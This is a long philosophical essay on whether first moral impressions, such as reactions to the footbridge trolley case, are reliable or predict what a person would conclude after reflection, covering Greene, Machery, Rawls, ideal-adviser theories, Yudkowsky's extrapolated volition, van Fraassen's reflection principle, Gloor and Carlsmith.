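The argument is stronger if it is about considered verdicts, because people get at least rough feedback on those. Someone who felt that a white lie to a friend was harmless, and was ashamed of it a month later, has learned something about which of her first reactions last. Over the years, her reactions to lies may come to resemble the judgments she would reach after reflection. But she has never acted in a footbridge case and lived with the result, so nothing has corrected her reaction to it.

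Intuitions that haven't been tested by feedback may still be accurate. Railton would say that a model built from years of dealing with people can extend to situations nobody has met. But people can also apply a rule of thumb too widely. Musschenga reports Cass Sunstein's suggestion that much of the repugnance at cloning comes from a rule against tampering with nature, which people apply where its original justification no longer holds. Greene's argument alone doesn't establish how often intuitions about unfamiliar cases are accurate and how often they overextend a rule. Finding out would take experiments that compare familiar with unfamiliar cases.

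*Conclusion*, a set of lecture slides on moral psychology, draws a harsher conclusion from the same ideas. It holds that an ethical argument that aims at knowledge cannot use verdicts on particular cases, or debatable principles, as premises unless they have inferential support. This also assumes that philosophers who use such verdicts are relying on fast processes. First impressions are fast by definition, but the assumption is doubtful for someone like Thomson, who thought about the switch case for decades. *Framing Effects*, from the same lecture series, counts even a carefully considered judgment as an intuition if the person accepts it independently of any inferential justification. A slow judgment may therefore not rest on an inference, and Greene's distrust of fast responses does not automatically extend to it.

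### Cases that separate what usually goes together

Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) attacks philosophers' use of imagined cases, moral and non-moral. His first premise is that verdicts on many such cases vary with the culture of the person judging, or with the order and wording of the cases, in ways that have no bearing on the truth. His second is that this happens because the cases share features that make judgment go wrong. They describe unusual situations, separate properties that go together in ordinary life, and mix what matters with incidental narrative detail. Other philosophical cases share these features, so he infers that verdicts on them are probably unreliable too, even where nobody has tested them. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about such cases.

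Machery's second premise lets him go beyond the cases that experimenters have tested. It is better than a bare statistic because it gives a reason why these particular verdicts should fail. But unusualness alone is not a very good reason. If a visitor from another planet boiled a child for amusement, the situation would be very strange, yet nobody would have trouble judging it.

A better reason to discount first impressions is that unusual cases can separate properties that normally occur together. Shoving a stranger in front of a vehicle is violent and ordinarily leaves more people dead than leaving him alone, but in the footbridge case it leaves fewer dead. If acts are wrong because of the net harm they do, and 95 out of 100 violent acts do net harm, then a person who reacts only to violence is right about violent acts 95% of the time. She is wrong, however, in every case that philosophers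 have built so that violence does net good. If violence is instead wrong in itself, whatever it achieves, she is right in both sorts of case. Her excellent record with ordinary violence is consistent with either possibility, so she can't use it to decide whether to trust her reaction to the footbridge case.

Where violence and net harm go together, a theory that condemns violence and a theory that condemns net harm give the same answer, so the case cannot help anyone choose between them. Philosophers therefore most want intuitions about cases where only one of the two is present, and if Machery is right, those are the cases where intuitions are least trustworthy.

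This also partly undermines the first impression as a forecast of what the person would judge after reflection. Reflection might lead her to notice that she had been treating violence as a sign of harm, and to change her verdict once she recognizes that the harm is absent. Or it might convince her that she had objected to the violence itself all along, in which case her first impression would stand. Either way, the footbridge case is still unusual after a year of thought, so Machery's argument gives reason to doubt her considered verdict as well as her first impression. If she reads Machery and agrees with him, she will instead suspend judgment, which no definite first impression would have predicted.

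### Reasoning has to start somewhere

Critics who tell people to replace first impressions with slow reasoning need to explain what that reasoning starts from. Singer starts from the claims that five deaths are worse than one and that one person's good matters no more than another's. He suggests that these are rational intuitions rather than evolved responses. He also points out that the minority who approved of pushing the man took longer to answer, which he takes as a sign that they had used reasoning to overcome an emotional reaction.

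Tersman answers that beliefs reached by reasoning can be debunked too. Singer distrusts common views on suicide and euthanasia because centuries of Christianity shaped them. But Christianity also taught that love should extend beyond one's own people, and that teaching could explain the appeal of impartiality whether or not impartiality is correct. The thought that five deaths are worse than one might come simply from treating badness as a quantity and noticing that five is more than one. Tersman remarks that a clever person who believes in angels can reach reasoned conclusions about how many of them could dance on the point of a needle. He thinks the debunking argument, if it works, threatens every moral belief, and he admits he does not welcome this.

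Singer's argument against the footbridge intuition itself includes the moral judgment that the age of a killing method doesn't matter. Almost everyone would agree with that judgment, but brain scans did not establish it. Shelly Kagan, quoted in the *Conclusion* slides, joins Huemer in asking critics what is especially wrong with moral intuitions. He thinks we confirm an intuition by checking whether it fits with others. Musschenga thinks deliberate reasoning is necessary but cannot replace intuitive thinking.

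This objection limits what the critics can establish about truth. Their effect on a person's considered verdict depends on whether they discount all intuitions or only some. Suppose a person starts with even odds on whether pushing the man is wrong, then weighs two independent considerations. Her impression of the case favors "wrong" by 3 to 1, and the principle that five deaths are worse than one favors "not wrong" by 2 to 1. Together they favor "wrong" by 3 to 2. If a general sceptic persuades her to halve the strength of both, which for odds means taking square roots, the odds become √3 to √2, or about 1.2 to 1. She is less sure but still judges that pushing him is wrong. If Singer persuades her to halve the strength of only the case impression, the odds become √3 to 2, and she concludes that pushing him is not wrong.

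## The first impression as a forecast of a considered verdict

Huemer and his critics disagree about whether first impressions are true. Other philosophers hold that the standard for judging a first impression is what the person would conclude after enough reflection, and that the impression is a fallible estimate of that conclusion. It may be badly wrong and still be the best evidence available before she has reflected. Its accuracy depends on how much reflection the standard requires, and philosophers have required very different amounts.

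### Rawls and reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Tersman defended the method against Singer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls reflective equilibrium the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

Rawls used "considered judgments" for the judgments a person starts from in reflective equilibrium, not for the considered verdict she ends with. The method excludes gut reactions, so her first impression of the footbridge case might not qualify as a starting point. If it does, she may still revise it later.

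How much she revises depends on which version of the method she uses. In the narrow version, she fits principles to the judgments she already has and revises only the few that don't fit, so most of her first impressions should survive. If she approves of throwing the switch and condemns pushing the man, for example, she looks for a principle that separates the two cases. In the wide version, she also has to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and some of those arguments favor pushing. Her first impression should therefore predict her considered verdict better under the narrow version than under the wide one.

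A person may give up a first impression even when a principle fits it perfectly. In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that people may want to change their judgments once they see the principles behind them. Someone might discover, for example, that all her trolley verdicts follow from a rule against killing by physical contact, and then decide that contact can't matter that much. According to the lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, Rawls cut his remark from the 1999 edition, though T. M. Scanlon treats the idea as central to the method of reflective equilibrium.

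The lecture notes also extend Greene's argument about fast responses to reflective equilibrium. If the method's starting judgments come from such responses, even indirectly, then fitting principles to them carries their errors into the principles, roughly as Aristotelian physicists built a system out of everyday expectations about motion. The argument may not work against every version of reflective equilibrium, as the notes acknowledge. Where it does work, it gives us reason to doubt that the considered verdict is true, but first impressions should still predict that verdict because it is built from them.

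### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Rawls offered a method for making up one's mind, but Roderick Firth went further in 1952 and proposed that moral claims are about an idealised response. On his account, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a summary by EPFL, the Swiss technical university, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can perceive or imagine everything, has no personal stake, feels no particular passions, is consistent and is otherwise normal. Firth excluded moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already had to know which acts are wrong.

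An ordinary person has little in common with such an observer. Her recoil from pushing the man may be a reaction that a dispassionate observer would lack, so it is hard to say how well it predicts his verdict.

Ideal adviser theories start from the person herself. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes "full information" accounts, whose defenders include Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. These hold that what is good for a person is determined by what she would want if she had accurate information about her options and what each would be like. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. With full information, she would not want to marry him. Michael Smith defended a comparable account of reasons for action, and in a moral version the better-informed self would determine which acts are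 wrong. The adviser should be easier to forecast than Firth's observer because she shares much of the forecaster's character, but Sobel reports a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised agent would want.

David Enoch asks why these theories idealise at all. People put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right and there would be no reason to change the battery. Likewise, if a person's responses make an act wrong, it is unclear why her first response should count less than her response after reflection.

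Sobel answers with the example of choosing a favorite ice cream flavor. To find out which flavor she likes best, a careful taster cleanses her palate between samples, varies the order and makes sure that she isn't still tasting toothpaste. She takes these precautions to get an accurate idea of what she is choosing between, without supposing that she has a correct favorite apart from her own tastes.

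This answer works well for ice cream but less well for trolley cases. A trolley story gives the relevant facts in a few sentences. The listener might imagine the man's fall more vividly, but she mostly lacks arguments, and Sobel's reason for idealising does not obviously cover those.

### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a machine that acts on people's extrapolated wishes, and his proposal explicitly includes arguments. He calls what a person would want under idealised conditions her volition, and extrapolates it in four main directions.

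The first is that she "knew more". Suppose a guest asks for orange juice, but the host finds only lemonade in the refrigerator. He brings the lemonade because he thinks she would have asked for it if she had known what was there. Yudkowsky's own example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

The second is that she "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. This adds conclusions she could have drawn from what she already knew. A man who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. Some of the talk may be news to him, but with enough time he could probably have worked out much of it alone. Thomson changed her mind about the switch case in this way, by considering a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself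 rather than by learning a new fact about trolleys. The difference matters to a forecaster because people can often list the facts they are missing, but it is much harder to list missing arguments, since someone who could state the argument would already have it.

The third direction is towards the person someone wishes she were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The last direction is towards what people would think if they "had grown up farther together", since the views someone would form alone in a padded cell are a poor guide to what she would think after years of living and arguing with others.

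In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), a reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell, Yudkowsky argues that a person may not know what her own morality implies. Chappell had taken it as beyond dispute that when Bob says abortion is wrong, Bob's own moral norms prohibit it. Yudkowsky replies that Bob has no direct access to the output of his own morality. He compares a morality to a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, with only six states, which writes more than 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it stops. Someone could have the machine's complete description and still not know what it will write.

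Bob's conviction is evidence of what his morality implies, but it is only a guess, made without working through all the considerations, and it could be wrong for several reasons. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or he may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. His Christian upbringing may still affect how he weighs the considerations, although he now rejects its influence. He may also think that the Bible determines what is right, and so add rules to his morality that he would drop if he gave up that belief.

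Chappell responded that Bob might be so stubborn that no fact or argument would change his mind. If Bob's morality is whatever he would believe after hearing all of them, then he cannot be mistaken about abortion, however illogical he is. This is a serious objection to treating Bob's considered verdict as the standard for his morality, but his first impression would still reliably predict that verdict, because his view would not change.

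Yudkowsky was frank in 2004 about how uncertain an extrapolation can be. He distinguished three difficulties:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or too hard to work out.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Someone might not want the banana if he got it, and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. She might agree at once, or only after long education and argument, or find the wish incomprehensible.

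A forecaster can express a spread of possible verdicts as probabilities. A muddled verdict is a worse problem, because there may be no definite answer to assign a probability to. The same problem arises if one person would reach different verdicts by reflecting in different ways. The forecast is also hard to check when the conclusion is so distant that the person cannot recognise it as her own.

He therefore advised people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. People are too unreliable at it, he wrote, and too inclined to interfere in others' lives in order to help them. He suggested that the machine should make it easier for people's distant future selves to forbid things than to demand them. An 80% chance that those selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, would be a reason not to destroy cheesecakes,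 but not much of a reason to fill people's lives with them.

### Forecasting one's own confidence

Yudkowsky also wrote of his proposed machine that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." Bas van Fraassen had already defended a similar rule for beliefs. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, generalises his reflection principle of 1984. In its numerical form, the principle requires a person's present confidence in a claim to equal the expected value of her future confidence:

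$$P(A)=\sum_x x\,P\big(p_t(A)=x\big)$$

Here *A* is the claim, *P* is her present probability, and *p<sub>t</sub>*(*A*) is the probability she will give *A* at a later time *t*.

Suppose a woman plans to spend a year studying whether it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. She thinks she is equally likely to end up 80% confident or 30% confident that it is wrong. Her confidence now should be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. Van Fraassen's more general version, which also covers people without exact probabilities, requires only that her present opinion lie between the lowest and highest she thinks she may come to hold.

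Her confidence that the push is wrong can differ from her forecast of her verdict. If she will judge the push wrong whenever her confidence after reflection is above one half, the chance of that verdict is exactly 50%, although her confidence now should be 55%. The two differ because a yes-or-no verdict leaves out how sure she would be of it.

Anyone who revises her probabilities by Bayes' theorem, and expects to keep doing so, satisfies the principle. The woman with the switch case began with a 50% probability that she would conclude on reflection that the bystander may act. Given the rates assumed earlier, there was a 60% chance that her first impression would be that the bystander may act, which would raise her probability to 75%, and a 40% chance that it would not, which would lower it to 12.5%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the probability she started with.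 She could be certain that consulting her feelings would change her probability, but she could not expect it to raise that probability on average.

Van Fraassen's main example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. Someone studies his manual and finds that his morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. The forecaster's own procedures already imply that his evening forecast is too high, so he has no reason to wait until morning to lower it.

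A moral judgment can have the same defect. Suppose the woman is 90% confident that pushing the man is wrong, but is sure that a year of honest study would bring her down to 30%. She hasn't read the arguments yet, but she already believes they would persuade her when she is thinking well, which is a reason to lower her confidence today. She can reasonably expect to change her mind, but not in a direction she can predict.

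The principle also limits how much weight a vivid impression can have. Van Fraassen imagines reading a convincing article and becoming 98% sure that croissants are healthy, while knowing that he very often changes his mind about such things. He thinks he can sometimes satisfy the principle anyway, because his later opinion may be too vague to have a single number. If the woman thinks there is a 30% chance that she will end up only 40% confident that the push is wrong, she can be at most 82% confident today, even if she would be certain in every other outcome (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82). The push may still *seem* as wrong as ever, just as the comprehension axiom still seems true to people who have rejected it.

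Philosophers first defended the principle with arguments about bets. Van Fraassen illustrates these with a boy who now values one block at three marbles, and knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He is willing to sell three marbles for one block today and to buy them back for nine blocks next year, so he can foresee losing eight blocks for nothing. Van Fraassen no longer relies on such arguments. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, report that critics think the arguments work only for people who are certain how confident they are, which is a lot to assume about moral beliefs. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) discusses an argument from accuracy that needs no bets. On this argument, a confidence of 0.5 is irrational if another, such as 0.3, is closer to every confidence the person might come to have.

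### Later selves that deserve no deference

Expecting to change one's mind is not always a reason to change it now. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the standard counterexamples to the reflection principle. In the best known, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. The principle requires someone who is certain she is about to take LSQ to be 99% confident already that she can fly.

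The principle can fail even when nobody is drugged. In an example from Patrick Maher, a person is 90% sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so eloquent that he can make her certain that he knows. According to the principle, on the supposition that she will end up certain of heads, she should be certain of heads now. But if Persi tells the truth when he knows and guesses at random when he doesn't, the right figure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. She should take his persuasion into account, but discount it for the chance that he is guessing. Someone about to hear a brilliant lecture in favor of pushing the man should apply a similar discount, though nobody can calculate its size.

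Van Fraassen defends the principle without adding exceptions. He thinks a drugged person's words may not express her genuine opinions, in which case the principle doesn't apply to them. For milder influences he appeals to integrity. He imagines scientists who discover that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism. One of them learns that his diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks this scientist should say that, having been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. The resolution is admirable, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what he will do, especially under influences he won't notice.

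Briggs builds the exception into the principle, so that a person must obey it if she is certain that she will learn only true evidence and will revise her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. If she is nearly certain of this, she should come close to obeying it. Maher (1992) denies that rationality requires the principle, but he thinks that in suitable conditions it is irrational to *bring about* a change in one's beliefs that violates it, which would be a reason not to take LSQ.

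Another of Briggs's examples, adapted from Luc Bovens, is closer to the situation of someone with a strong first impression. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists like her come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, because expecting evidence is not the same as having it. This view seems too generous to her if most of the other discoveries turned out to be false, since their failure rate is evidence about hers. It is more reasonable if true discoveries raise the same doubts. Similarly, a person who learns that most people abandon a certain moral impression after studying the arguments should ask whether they did so because they understood the case better.

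Idealised conditions exclude most of these troubles by definition. A fully informed self has forgotten nothing, believes no falsehoods and is not under the influence of the drug LSQ, so one should defer to her more than to one's actual self next year. But someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. In Briggs's own example, an agnostic considers a doctoral program whose professors hold that people may choose what to believe, and she expects to leave it 90% confident that God exists. Briggs says she should not treat her enrollment as evidence for God. The question is harder for a student who expects a department full of utilitarians to convince her that she should push the man. She should lower her confidence in her first impression now if they will convince her with good arguments, but not if they will only change what she accepts as a good argument. She may be unable to tell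 in advance which will happen.

Applying the principle to moral verdicts also extends it. Spohn (2023) restricts it to empirical claims and thinks that the formal sciences need different methods. A moral verdict reached by thought alone is in this respect more like a proof than a weather report. Standard probability theory assumes that people have already drawn every logical consequence of their beliefs, so it can represent a person who "knew more" but not what that person would gain by having "thought faster". Neither van Fraassen's general version of the principle nor his point about the weather forecaster requires Bayesian revision. If the woman can already tell which way a year of good thinking would move her view, she has no reason to wait a year before changing it.

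## The doubt that there is one considered verdict to forecast

After a year of good thinking about the footbridge case, the woman who forecasts her own verdict might condemn the push if she had read certain arguments in one order and approve of it if she had read them in another. If both orders are reasonable, she has no single considered verdict, as her forecast assumes she does, and her first impression cannot be right or wrong about it.

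Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, asks what people are unsure about when they are unsure about morality. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, people are unsure about those, but Gloor thinks there probably are none. He suggests that people can still be right or wrong about their "idealized values", meaning what they would value if perfectly wise and informed. On this view, someone who changes her mind because of a good argument may have learned something about herself.

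Even in that state, she might stay undecided, or small changes in how she reflected might leave her confident of very different things. Gloor calls such values under-defined, meaning that even a complete description of the person would not single out one set of values as hers. Values can be under-defined to different degrees. Someone may have a definite view of torturing people for fun but not of the footbridge case.

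### What idealising is supposed to achieve

Gloor draws on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examines the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, only if, and because she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The word "because" distinguishes this view from belief in independent moral facts. Someone who believes in such facts could agree that well-informed people value the right things, but would say that those people detect a value that was already there.

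The view is attractive because it lets people be mistaken about what matters without requiring independent moral facts. One of Carlsmith's examples is Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. Another is Betty, who doesn't know that her passion for a cause comes from a wish to impress a friend, and who would reject it if she knew.

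These two mistakes differ in what the facts can settle. Alfred wants to make a conscious animal happy, and the facts about the robot show that he is failing. Betty's discovery leaves her with a passion for the cause and a dislike of where that passion came from, and the facts don't settle which of the two should guide her. Someone else could make the same discovery and carry on with the cause untroubled. Carlsmith suspects that the view gets too much of its appeal from cases like Alfred's, when most of the difficult cases are like Betty's.

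Both kinds of mistake can affect a first impression of the footbridge case. A woman who objects to the push because she misread the story and thinks the man is too light to stop the trolley is in Alfred's position. If she instead learns that her recoil is an evolved response to physical violence, she is in Betty's.

Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose program stores the goal of making paperclips in a fixed place. Engineers could make this robot much better informed and then check that the goal was still there. He assumes that people have no such place, and that idealisation has to form definite values out of their tangled feelings, habits and principles. On this view, a person's values are whatever the idealisation procedure produces, so nobody can defend a procedure on the grounds that it leaves her values unchanged.

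### Could anyone be fully informed?

The obvious way to idealise a person is to give her more information, but philosophers disagree about how much. Murphy (1999) notes that Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton appeal to perfect or full information, while Richard Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. Of the three, only Railton asks what the informed person would want her actual self to want.

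Full information may also be impossible. Sobel once argued that a person could not know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because she would have to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anybody, and after the first she no longer could. David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb raised similar doubts about whether one person could accurately forecast every life open to her. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two strong intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, but concludes that the theories should be abandoned. Sobel still considers informed-desire theories of well-being the most plausible available.

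Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from the common thought that with enough information we could evaluate our options effectively. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, identifies two objections in it. One is that the fully informed adviser may care about different things from the person she advises. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends their faults. An adviser who fully grasped how this hurts them would have to feel for them, but if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her.

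Rosati's other objection is that the idea of such an adviser may be incoherent. It takes one sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others and another sort to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone changeable enough to appreciate both might have no personality left on which to base a preference for either. Norlin replies that this makes the adviser hard to imagine but doesn't show that she is impossible. He adds that Rosati might accept an adviser who knew only as much as the person being advised could know.

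These are objections to theories about what is good for a person, and they lose some force when the question is whether to push a man off a bridge. A trolley story contains few facts, so nothing like the first-kiss problem arises. The worry about personality applies better. One reader may feel keen horror at pushing the man while another calmly weighs the five deaths, and it isn't obvious which temperament an ideal judge should have. Norlin's more modest adviser doesn't help here. What a person can take in could depend on what she has already taken in, so the order in which she learns things may matter more to this adviser than to one who knows everything at once.

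### Choosing how to reflect

Gloor describes a person in near-ideal conditions for reflection. She lives in a comfortable house by a lake and has a superintelligent adviser that tries to stay neutral about values. She can have it simulate copies of herself, for instance to find out what she would value if she had read the philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after the blog *LessWrong* instead of before it.

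Even there she has to make decisions that could affect which views she ends up with. If she thinks alone for years, loneliness may distort her judgment. If she invites friends, she may drift towards their views. She can have her mind enhanced, but then she has to decide whether to trust the person she has become. With the outside world on pause, nobody needs rescuing, so she may be less inclined to devote her life to an urgent cause than she would have been at home. Gloor doubts that any one way of making these choices is right for everybody.

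Carlsmith considers a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. After reading it, she would say it had opened her eyes, but today she might call it brainwashing. She can predict its effect perfectly and still not know whether an ideal process of reflection would include reading it.

Even someone who knew every fact would have to decide how much weight to give simple principles against verdicts on particular cases, which makes it hard to show that one procedure for reflection is best regardless of what she thinks. The success of simple theories in physics may not justify favoring simple principles in morality. If those theories succeeded because the truth about physics is often simple, that reason doesn't apply to morality on the assumption that there is no independent moral truth.

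She could instead reflect using the procedure she favors now. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends a version of this against Rosati by treating a person's ideals about who to become as part of what already motivates her. But that person may be as torn about how to reflect as about the footbridge. She may also favor a bad procedure, such as one that fixes her beliefs early and leaves her permanently misinformed.

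Choosing a procedure for reflection by asking which one a person would favor after reflecting well is circular. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on the question using the best system. Requiring that the person approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, because someone who could brainwash them into caring only about paperclips could probably also make them grateful for the brainwashing. Adding checks doesn't end the problem either, because even if ten copies of the person thought about each step for a thousand years, one could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies.

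Consistency may seem a safer demand, but it also leaves several possible outcomes. Suppose the woman believes that the bystander may throw the switch, that pushing the man is wrong, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. At least one of these beliefs has to go. There are three ways to become consistent by giving up just one, and so three candidates for her ideal self:

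| | The switch | The push | A relevant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives up her approval of the switch | wrong | wrong | no |
| She gives up her objection to the push | permissible | permissible | no |
| She gives up her belief that the cases are alike | permissible | wrong | yes |
| What two of the three selves believe | permissible | wrong | no |

Each of the three selves has changed exactly one belief, so she can't choose between them by picking the one that changed least. If she gives stronger beliefs more weight, she has to decide whether strength means how vivid a belief is, how long she has held it, or how much else depends on it. If she lets the selves vote on each question, the majority gives her back the inconsistent beliefs she started with, because two of the three approve of the switch, two condemn the push, and two see no relevant difference. Some voting rules prevent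 this, but she would have to choose one.

### Why idealise without moral facts?

Sobel answered David Enoch's challenge with the example of tasting ice cream, but the challenge is more pressing if different ways of reflecting can give different results. According to Sobel, Enoch grants that idealised responses give better answers than people's actual ones.

Enoch doesn't accept that better answers are justification enough, because many theories could in principle be rigged to produce the right answers. People already trust a calm, informed reaction more than a hasty one, but Enoch thinks this is because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that it brings them closer to a truth that doesn't depend on them. Sobel points out that Enoch concedes his argument does not defeat a theory that openly revises the ordinary idea of value. Several leading defenders of idealisation offer their theories as revisions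 of this kind.

Sobel replies that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, not a desire for its object as it really is. He adds that people don't experience informed preferences as foreign to them. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, has no reason to experience the suggestion to try some as foreign. *Normative Reasons* argues, by analogy with color, that idealising requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Even if colors depend on how things look to people, a person could still get the color of a wall wrong in bad light. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

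Sobel's reply, which doesn't obviously cover missing arguments, is no help in deciding which of two arguments the woman should hear first.

If there are independent moral facts, one verdict on the push is correct, but she might not reach it. Two reasonable ways of reflecting could still lead her to different verdicts, at least one of them false. Her first impression would then be true or false about the push, but there would be no single considered verdict for it to predict.

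### One reader, two orders

Suppose the woman leans slightly towards condemning the push, and that she will spend her year considering two arguments. One involves a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. The other is Singer's evolutionary argument against trusting the aversion to pushing.

If she starts with the surgeon, she is horrified and looks for an explanation. She settles on the principle that nobody may use a person's body to save others. This principle rules out the surgeon's act and the push but permits the switch, because the workman's presence on the side track does nothing to save the five. When she reads the evolutionary argument, she agrees that it might discredit a feeling with no principle behind it. But she now has a principle that explains all three cases and doesn't depend on physical contact, so she keeps her objection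 to the push.

If she starts with the evolutionary argument, she has only a feeling to set against it. She decides not to trust the feeling and adopts the principle that one should save as many lives as possible. Then she reads about the surgeon and is horrified, but she has just learned to expect horror at this sort of violence. She can also say that real surgeons who did such things would frighten people away from hospitals. So she keeps her principle and approves of the push.

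She has heard the same two arguments in each case, believes nothing false about the trolley and makes no obvious error. A simple model shows where the divergence comes from. Suppose odds represent how strongly she leans towards "wrong", and her first impression favors "wrong" by 3 to 2. At full strength, the surgeon argument favors "wrong" by 4 to 1 and the evolutionary argument favors "not wrong" by 4 to 1. If she gives both their full weight, they cancel, and she ends at 3 to 2 for "wrong" whichever comes first. Since the odds can be multiplied in any order with the same result, something else must explain the divergence.

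Gloor mentions a model of deliberation in which a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she brings everything she knows so far into balance. To imitate this, suppose that once she has settled on a principle after the first argument, an argument against it has only half its strength, which for odds means the square root. With the surgeon first:

$$\frac{3}{2}\times 4\times\frac{1}{\sqrt 4}=3$$

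With the evolutionary argument first:

$$\frac{3}{2}\times\frac{1}{4}\times\sqrt 4=\frac{3}{4}$$

She leans 3 to 1 towards "wrong" in the first case and 4 to 3 towards "not wrong" in the second.

A critic could say that the halving is simply a bias, and that an ideal thinker would reweigh the first argument in light of the second. This is a good objection to the model, where each argument has a correct strength before she hears it, but it is less convincing against the story. There, how much the surgeon case should move her depends on whether she is entitled to distrust her horror, and how far she should distrust it depends on whether a good principle supports it. She can reread the arguments in the opposite order, but she will already hold one of the two principles when she does.

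### Convergence, tolerance and choice

Perhaps she hasn't thought for long enough, and with more arguments, checking and time, both routes might lead to the same verdict. Carlsmith treats this as a real possibility, but nobody has ever completed such a process, so it remains a hope. Even agreement would not be entirely reassuring, because every route might include some idea that wins over anyone who encounters it, like the novel that converts people to egoism.

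Gloor considers whether people should reflect as open-mindedly as possible in case sophisticated thinkers would converge, which is roughly what he takes moral realism to predict. He thinks this is good advice for someone who finds the choice between moral views arbitrary, because she has nothing to lose. But someone with a firm conviction may give up something she cares about by reflecting this way, and if thinkers do not converge, she may get only the result of one procedure among many in return.

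Another reply is to accept that reflection may lead to a single verdict on some moral questions but not on others. Gloor compares morality with athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter train for different bodies, and neither has misunderstood what fitness is, but someone who never exercises is unfit by either standard. Similarly, every reasonable route of reflection might lead the woman to condemn killing for fun, while different routes lead her to different verdicts on the footbridge case. Her impressions about killing for fun could then still be right or wrong as forecasts, and only her impressions about cases like the footbridge would have no single verdict to forecast.

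Carlsmith answers that a person has to choose at some point, and that no hypothetical self has authority over her unless she grants it. When a friend worried that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow that self. Gloor agrees that people must form convictions at some stage, but finds no single right moment for it. A reader asked him what would stop someone from changing her mind again when she heard a better argument, short of refusing to listen. Gloor replied that by a conviction he means little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that he expects occasional surprises.

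This is hard to refute, because a person would still have to choose any procedure offered in its place. But Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. She could pick whichever procedure gives the verdict she already likes. Her first impression would then match her considered verdict perfectly, but only because she chose the procedure that made them match.

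### What the impression could still be evidence of

If the woman could hear the arguments in either order, and the order would change her verdict, her impression that the push is wrong can't be evidence of *the* verdict she would reach. It could still be evidence of how many reasonable routes lead to "wrong". If three-quarters of them do, "wrong" is the better guess for a route picked at random, and nobody could forecast her verdict with more than 75% accuracy without knowing the route. If she knows she is about to join a department where everyone teaches the evolutionary argument first, she can forecast what she will actually conclude, but that conclusion is no more her verdict on reflection than one she would have reached by another reasonable route.

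The strength of her impression may also help determine whether there is a single verdict. In the model, an impression that favors "wrong" by 3 to 2 is overturned in one order but not the other. If it favored "wrong" by 3 to 1, she would end at 6 to 1 with the surgeon first and 3 to 2 with the evolutionary argument first, and would condemn the push both times. Any impression stronger than 2 to 1 survives both orders. These odds measure how much weight she would give the impression while deliberating, which may differ from how vivid it feels.

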